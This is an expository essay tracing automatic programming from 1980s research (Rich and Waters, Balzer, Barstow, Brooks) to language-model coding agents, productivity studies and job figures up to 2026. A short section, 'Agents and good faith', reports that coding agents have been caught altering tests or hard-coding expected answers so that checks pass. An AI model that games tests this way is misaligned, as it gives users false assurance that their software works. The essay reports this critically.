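Rich and Waters argued in 1992 that anyone building an automatic programming system had to give something up, as they had themselves. They began with what they called the "cocktail party" description, in which an end user writes a brief request, a system that knows only about programming turns it into an efficient program, and "there will be no more programming". They listed six myths behind this description but did not attribute it to anyone, so it is good evidence of what people said about the field but not of what its researchers promised.

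The imagined system serves non-programmers, works in any subject, and needs no human help. Serving non-programmers requires knowledge of the subject. A manager can ask simply for "a new accounting system" only because an accountant will fill in what the request leaves out. An analyst then turns the accountant's version into a specification, and a programmer turns that into code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting. A system that replaced the whole chain would need expert knowledge of accounting, and if it were also general-purpose, it would need expert knowledge of every subject.

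So builders chose two of the three. Database query tools were not general-purpose, fourth-generation languages were not meant for non-programmers, and the Apprentice was not fully automatic. The argument was sound in 1992, when Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was close to such broad expertise, but it would not apply to a system that knew a fair amount about nearly every subject.

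### What a specification leaves out

Their octal-number program, which returns −1 for invalid input, shows that the trouble does not lie only in vague English. Each way of describing it leaves different questions open:

| Question | English description | Six examples | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which base? | Eight | The reader must guess | Eight |
| Is a sign allowed? | Unclear | Not a minus; a plus is unclear | No |
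| What if there are two numbers? | Invalid | Unclear | Invalid |
| What if the number is too big for the machine? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

On a computer whose largest whole number is 32,767, the last question arises when someone enters 100000, the base-eight form of 32,768. Rich and Waters imagined a system, which no one had built, that would point this out so that the user could ask for −1 in that case too. If the user later decided to allow minus signs, the system would warn that −1 could now be either an error or a genuine answer.

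For anything larger, they thought a complete list of requirements was impossible. It is easy to say, for example, that a cash machine's user inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount. But someone also has to decide what every screen looks like, how to protect the passwords from the bank's own staff, and what happens if the line to the central computer fails halfway through. The bank also wants a program that is fast, readable and cheap, and these goals conflict.

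Software specifications work between people because programmers try in good faith to provide what the customer evidently wants. Rich and Waters compared this to a contract, which works only if both sides want it to. An automatic system would need to make the same effort, by making sensible assumptions and explaining them. Deductive synthesis does not do this; it guarantees only that a program meets the letter of its specification.

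This also explains why they expected end users to become programmers. People discover what they want by trying early versions, so somebody has to keep revising, testing and correcting the description, whatever language it is in. Their example was the spreadsheet, which freed office workers from depending on programmers, but maintaining a complicated spreadsheet for years is very much like maintaining a program. They also did not expect programming teams to disappear, because people would use most of the gain to build "applications that are enormous rather than merely huge".

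### The researchers' case for automation

Robert Balzer, of the University of Southern California, defended a version of automatic programming that already allowed for many of these objections. In a 1985 review of his group's fifteen years of work, he used the term to cover obtaining a specification, checking that it was the intended one, and translating it with human guidance until a compiler could take over. He saw the greatest benefit in maintenance. Programmers usually have to modify optimised code, with the original idea scattered across it. If translation took little effort, they could change the clear specification and derive the program again.

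His group used transformations, rules that replace one piece of a program with an equivalent piece. In the octal program, a clear way to evaluate the digits 1, 2, 4 is to multiply each by its power of eight and add the results: 64 + 16 + 4 = 84. One set of rules turns this into two loops, and another merges the loops. A last rule, known as Horner's rule, replaces the powers with repeated multiplication by eight: (1 × 8 + 2) × 8 + 4 = 84. The order matters, because if an earlier rule had sped up the calculation of the powers on its own, Horner's rule could no longer have been applied. Choosing the order was as hard as guiding a theorem prover, and Rich and Waters reported that systems that relied on the user's advice about the order were still not in use outside the laboratory by 1992.

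In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984), David Barstow argued from the user's side that many people have questions a computer could answer but no interest in programming. He defined an automatic programming system as one that lets such people describe a problem in the terms of their own field, imprecisely and incompletely, and produces programs that run on real data. He accepted that each system would therefore be specific to one field.

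He worked in oil exploration at Schlumberger, which measures the rock around boreholes. He and his colleagues studied FORTRAN programs of 50 to 200 pages that estimate how much of the rock is water, oil or various minerals. The hard part was the amount of geological knowledge involved, which kept changing, rather than inventing algorithms. In one of his examples, a program must find five unknown quantities from four equations, which is impossible in general. But a specialist knows that silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the instruments cannot tell the two apart. Treating them as one material leaves four unknowns.

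The group built a system called φ0. A specialist entered a model of the rock as a diagram and equations, and φ0 solved the equations and wrote the program. It did in seconds or minutes what had taken hours or days. But it was never widely used, mainly because it handled only equations, and specialists also wanted to write instructions like "do this first" and "if the result is implausible, try that".

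### Parnas and Brooks

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence, and wrote a series of essays on why the software could not be trusted. In one, he remarked that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism" for using a higher-level language. He argued that what people called a specification usually described a method of solving the problem, not just the problem itself.

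This fits nearly everything that had sold well. FORTRAN users wrote formulas and loops, and users of The Last One chose jumps from a menu. Barstow himself had co-written the remark "No matter how high the level, it's still programming". But "always" is too strong. Manna and Waldinger's specification for division contains no method for dividing, and a request to Holberton's generator for a sorting program contains no method for sorting. Calling these specifications programs in a very high-level language would make the claim true by definition.

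Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, quoted Parnas with approval in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided software work into an essential part, deciding exactly what the program should do and how its pieces fit together, and an accidental part, expressing those decisions in a form the computer accepts. Earlier advances had reduced the accidental part. He argued that a new tool that removed the rest of it could give a tenfold gain only if that part made up at least nine tenths of all the work, so that no more than a tenth remained. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

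The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the size of f, which Brooks judged from experience without offering measurements. The figures from the time mostly support him. A program generator that doubled productivity had in effect removed half the work. In Schlumberger's programs, Barstow found that only about a quarter of the calculating code carried out the central calculations, the kind φ0 could write. The other three quarters dealt with special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100 per cent of the space in the rock. If effort is proportional to the amount of code, even a perfect φ0 would have made writing a complete program only 1.33 times as fast.

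For a manager who wanted one sales report, however, a query tool could remove more than nine tenths of the work, because its designers had already made most of the decisions. Brooks acknowledged that generators worked well for problems with few parameters and well-understood methods, such as sorting, but doubted that this would extend to ordinary software. His limit also holds only if tools help people express decisions but not make them. The Requirements Apprentice was an early attempt to help people make decisions, and in its one published session it helped an analyst find a mistake that had remained in a benchmark for specification methods.

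## Language models that write programs, 2021 to 2026

In 1992 Rich and Waters saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence would soon know enough about accounting, banking and everything else to write programs for people who couldn't program. Language models have since closed much of that gap, without relying on proofs or a hand-built library of clichés. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes the start of a document, estimates how likely each possible next word or fragment is, adds one, and repeats. When the document starts with a request for a program, a likely continuation is a program that meets it. The model learns the programming language's grammar and facts about accounting from its training text, so nobody has to supply them separately.

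### From a sentence to a program

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues tested language models on short programming tasks that a beginner in Python should manage. Each task had a brief description, usually one sentence, and three tests. Less than 1 per cent of the models' training text came from web pages containing code. The largest model still solved 59.6 per cent of the tasks, where a task counted as solved if at least one of 80 attempts passed all three tests.

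One task asked for the smallest missing element in a sorted list. The model's program starts a counter at 0, goes through the list, and adds one for each item that is no bigger than the counter's current value. It correctly returns 3 for the list 0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15, and it passes the other two tests. But for the list 0, 0, 2 it returns 3 instead of 1, because the repeated 0 raises the counter twice. Neither the request nor the tests covered repeated items. The language model needed only a sentence and three examples, but it could not guarantee that its program matched the request. Deductive synthesis would have guaranteed this, but someone would have had to write the request in logic.

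Even the best of these models generally could not predict a program's output for a given input. On one set of tasks, however, four rounds of hints in plain English raised the success rate from 30 to 65 per cent.

### Letting the model run the program

A coding agent can run a program and read the result, so it doesn't have to predict the output. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, described the usual workflow in *Agentic Programming* (2026). A programmer types a request, often adding saved documents with guidelines. The agent creates and edits files, runs the code, looks at the test results and continues, often for a long time. The programmer then reviews the work.

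Suppose someone asks an agent to make Rich and Waters's octal program accept a plus sign. The agent changes the code, adds a test that "+17" gives 15, and runs all the tests. An old test now fails because it expects −1, the signal for invalid input, whenever the text starts with a sign. Running the tests exposes the conflict, much as the Requirements Apprentice did with its library books, but the agent still has to decide whether the old test is out of date or checks a requirement the user forgot to mention.

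Tests still give programmers a great advantage. Willison (2026), in *Coding After Coders*, said that programmers "have it easy" compared with lawyers, who cannot automatically check a legal brief for things an AI made up. But somebody has to choose the right tests. The internet company Cloudflare used agents to write and review a new version of Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to the blog essay *Let's talk about LLMs*, the first public release could not run even the toolkit's basic default application, and apparently had many security flaws. Cloudflare had brought over the original tests feature by feature, and missed some that check whether security measures fail safely.

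As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some models can also find algorithms, which was the original aim of program synthesis. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are changed further. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 7 × 7 = 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm is applied twice. AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which a computer can score the attempts.

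### Forecasts since 2023

The computer scientist Matt Welsh predicted in his January 2023 essay "The End of Programming" that trained AI models would replace most conventional software, and that AI would write whatever ordinary programs people still needed, with humans at best supervising. He gave no firm date for either change. He still held the first view when he spoke to Communications of the ACM for *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. He said people who saw the new tools as a way to translate English into code were missing the point.

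Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific predictions in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) dates the talk to March 2025. Amodei expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within "three to six months", and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He also expected, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that within two to four years AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer.

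| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh: trained models replace most programs | No date | Has not happened; agents write conventional programs, in large quantities |
| Welsh: AI writes the remaining programs | No date | Largely true at Anthropic |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Anthropic reported over 90% for September 2026 |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not true at Anthropic by then |
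| Amodei: AI can do anything a person can on a computer | 2027 to 2029 | Not yet due |

Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but his forecast did not come true on time even at his own company. He later insisted that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, said this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged lines (those accepted into the shared code) nearer 50 per cent, though the figure would be higher if it included single-use scripts. By May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of merged code. If the later figure of 90 per cent counts the same thing, Anthropic probably reached it eight to twelve months after the deadline. That is a fairly small error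 for a forecast of such a large change, since the share had been in the low single digits in February 2025.

### What a share of code measures

The figure for September comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026) pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. It did say that engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line.

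People may still do much of the work when AI writes a high share of the code. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 900, AI's share is 90 per cent, although the engineer types as much as before. In 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at IBM 704 installations, while people still made all the decisions about what programs should do. The share for agents is harder to interpret, because an agent may also have chosen the algorithm and found the bug, or may have typed out a design that an engineer explained in detail.

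Counting lines is also misleading because agents produce so many of them. In the filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer from July to September at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Its figure for the previous quarter was eight times, and in *When AI builds itself* Anthropic called even that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarised METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. That would be a very large gain, though far smaller than the increase in code. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

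Companies' figures for AI-written code are hard to compare because they count different things. Alphabet said in late 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share similar to Anthropic's in April 2026, but his figure covered code that models were "authoring or co-authoring". The 70 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* covers all code written "with Claude Code assistance", which could include code written mostly by a person.

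There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of code written by AI across the industry. The broadest evidence is about the volume of code. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reported that an MIT study of 100,000 developers found 17 times as much code but only about 30 per cent more software. Taken at face value, that is about 13 times as much code for each piece of software.

### Do programmers get more done?

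Early trials had conflicting results. About 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company took part in trials of GitHub Copilot, which then suggested completions as people typed. Communications of the ACM reported that developers randomly chosen to have access to it completed over 25 per cent more tasks. The gain was 27 to 39 per cent for less experienced developers and 8 to 13 per cent for senior ones.

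METR tested experienced developers on open-source projects between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20 per cent slower. The developers had expected to be 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The tools have changed greatly since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

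METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected the most benefit were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

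METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to avoid the refusals by giving everyone an AI model, but not the same one. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that further trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured goal. It also compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

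Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when the firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

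CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, reported similar trouble in 2026, and *Let's talk about LLMs* gives its main figures. Only 70.8 per cent of attempts to add changes to a team's main code succeeded, the lowest rate in over five years. CircleCI recommends 90 per cent. Teams also took 13 per cent longer than a year earlier to repair the main code after a failure. For a team that makes five changes a day, a fall from 90 to 70 per cent means one extra failure a day. If each takes an hour to fix, that adds about 250 hours of work a year.

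CircleCI blamed the failures on AI-written changes, but its figures compare one year with the next, so other causes may have contributed. The automated checks also caught these failures, as intended. Chen and Stratton's study better isolates the effect of AI, and it also suggests that agents write code faster than teams can check it.

### Agents and good faith

An agent that gets an incomplete request has to try to provide what the customer evidently wants, as Rich and Waters expected of a good programmer. For instance, an agent asked to make a failing test pass could either repair the program or delete the test.

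Developers and outside testers have caught models from several companies cheating in this way, by altering tests or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. For instance, an agent could pass Rich and Waters's six examples for the octal program by storing the six answers, but the program would fail on other numbers.

So a model's skill at writing code doesn't guarantee that it will act in good faith. Even an agent that never cheats can make a foolish assumption about what the user wanted, as an honest programmer can.

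### Vibe coding, agentic programming and automatic programming

The various names for working this way differ mainly in how much they leave to the programmer. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" for a style in which you "forget that the code even exists". The programmer says what they want and judges whether the result seems to work. Karpathy accepted whatever the model wrote, ran it and pasted any error messages back in without comment. If the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

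Fowler preferred the term "agentic programming" for work in which people still care about the code and often review it in detail. They remain responsible for what the software does and how it works. He expected them to spend more time on the guidelines and checks for the agent, and on understanding the customer's field.

In January 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis and blogs as antirez, revived the term "automatic programming" to mean producing software with AI while closely following the programmer's own vision, sometimes down to how to write a single function. He considered the resulting code his own. "Programming is now automatic, vision is not (yet)," he wrote. In a later post, he compared the programmer to Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project mostly by deciding its direction and talking to the people in charge of each part, and does not read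 every change line by line.

In the 1980s, "automatic" described the ideal of a system that needed no help from a programmer. Sanfilippo instead uses it for the style that needs an expert, and calls the style closer to the 1980s ideal "vibe coding".

### Jobs, and whether this time is different

US statistics distinguish computer programmers, who write code to somebody else's design, from software developers, who also work out what to build. The first group is roughly Hopper's coders. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* collects the official figures:

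| Occupation | 2000 | 2019 | 2024, by a different count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | About 700,000 | 425,000 | 121,200 |
| Software developers | About 700,000 | 1.71 million | About 1.7 million |

The figures for 2000 and 2019 count full-time employees in a survey of households. The government then changed its categories and ended the developer series, so the last column does not show that programmers' jobs fell by 70 per cent in five years or that developers' jobs stopped growing. Between 2000 and 2019, the two groups together grew by about half, while the number of programmers fell by about 40 per cent. Both changes came before language models could write useful programs. The figures end before coding agents became common, so they do not measure agents' effect on employment.

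The best argument for continuity is that cheaper software has always led people to want more of it. The publisher Tim O'Reilly imagined AI making programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for software grew twentyfold, so the world would need twice as many programmers. Brooks's argument also suggests that the gains will be limited. *Let's talk about LLMs* cites his rule of thumb that coding takes only a sixth of a software schedule. Eliminating it would make projects 1.2 times as fast, almost the same as the 1.18 implied by Hopper's figures. But Brooks gave half of the schedule to testing, which agents can also do. If they took over all the coding and testing, leaving only the third he gave to planning, projects would be three times as fast.

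The argument for a break with the past is that language models may take over more of the programmer's job. No improvement to FORTRAN would have enabled it to analyse the customer's problem, but language models went from failing two fifths of a set of beginners' exercises in 2021 to helping to find a new algorithm in 2025. Amodei accepted that people would be more productive as long as AI was bad at some parts of the job, but he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off". O'Reilly's arithmetic works only if people still do some of the work. If each program needs a tenth of the human work, demand must grow tenfold to keep the same number of people employed. If it needs a hundredth, demand must grow a hundredfold, and if it needs none, more demand will not create work for programmers.
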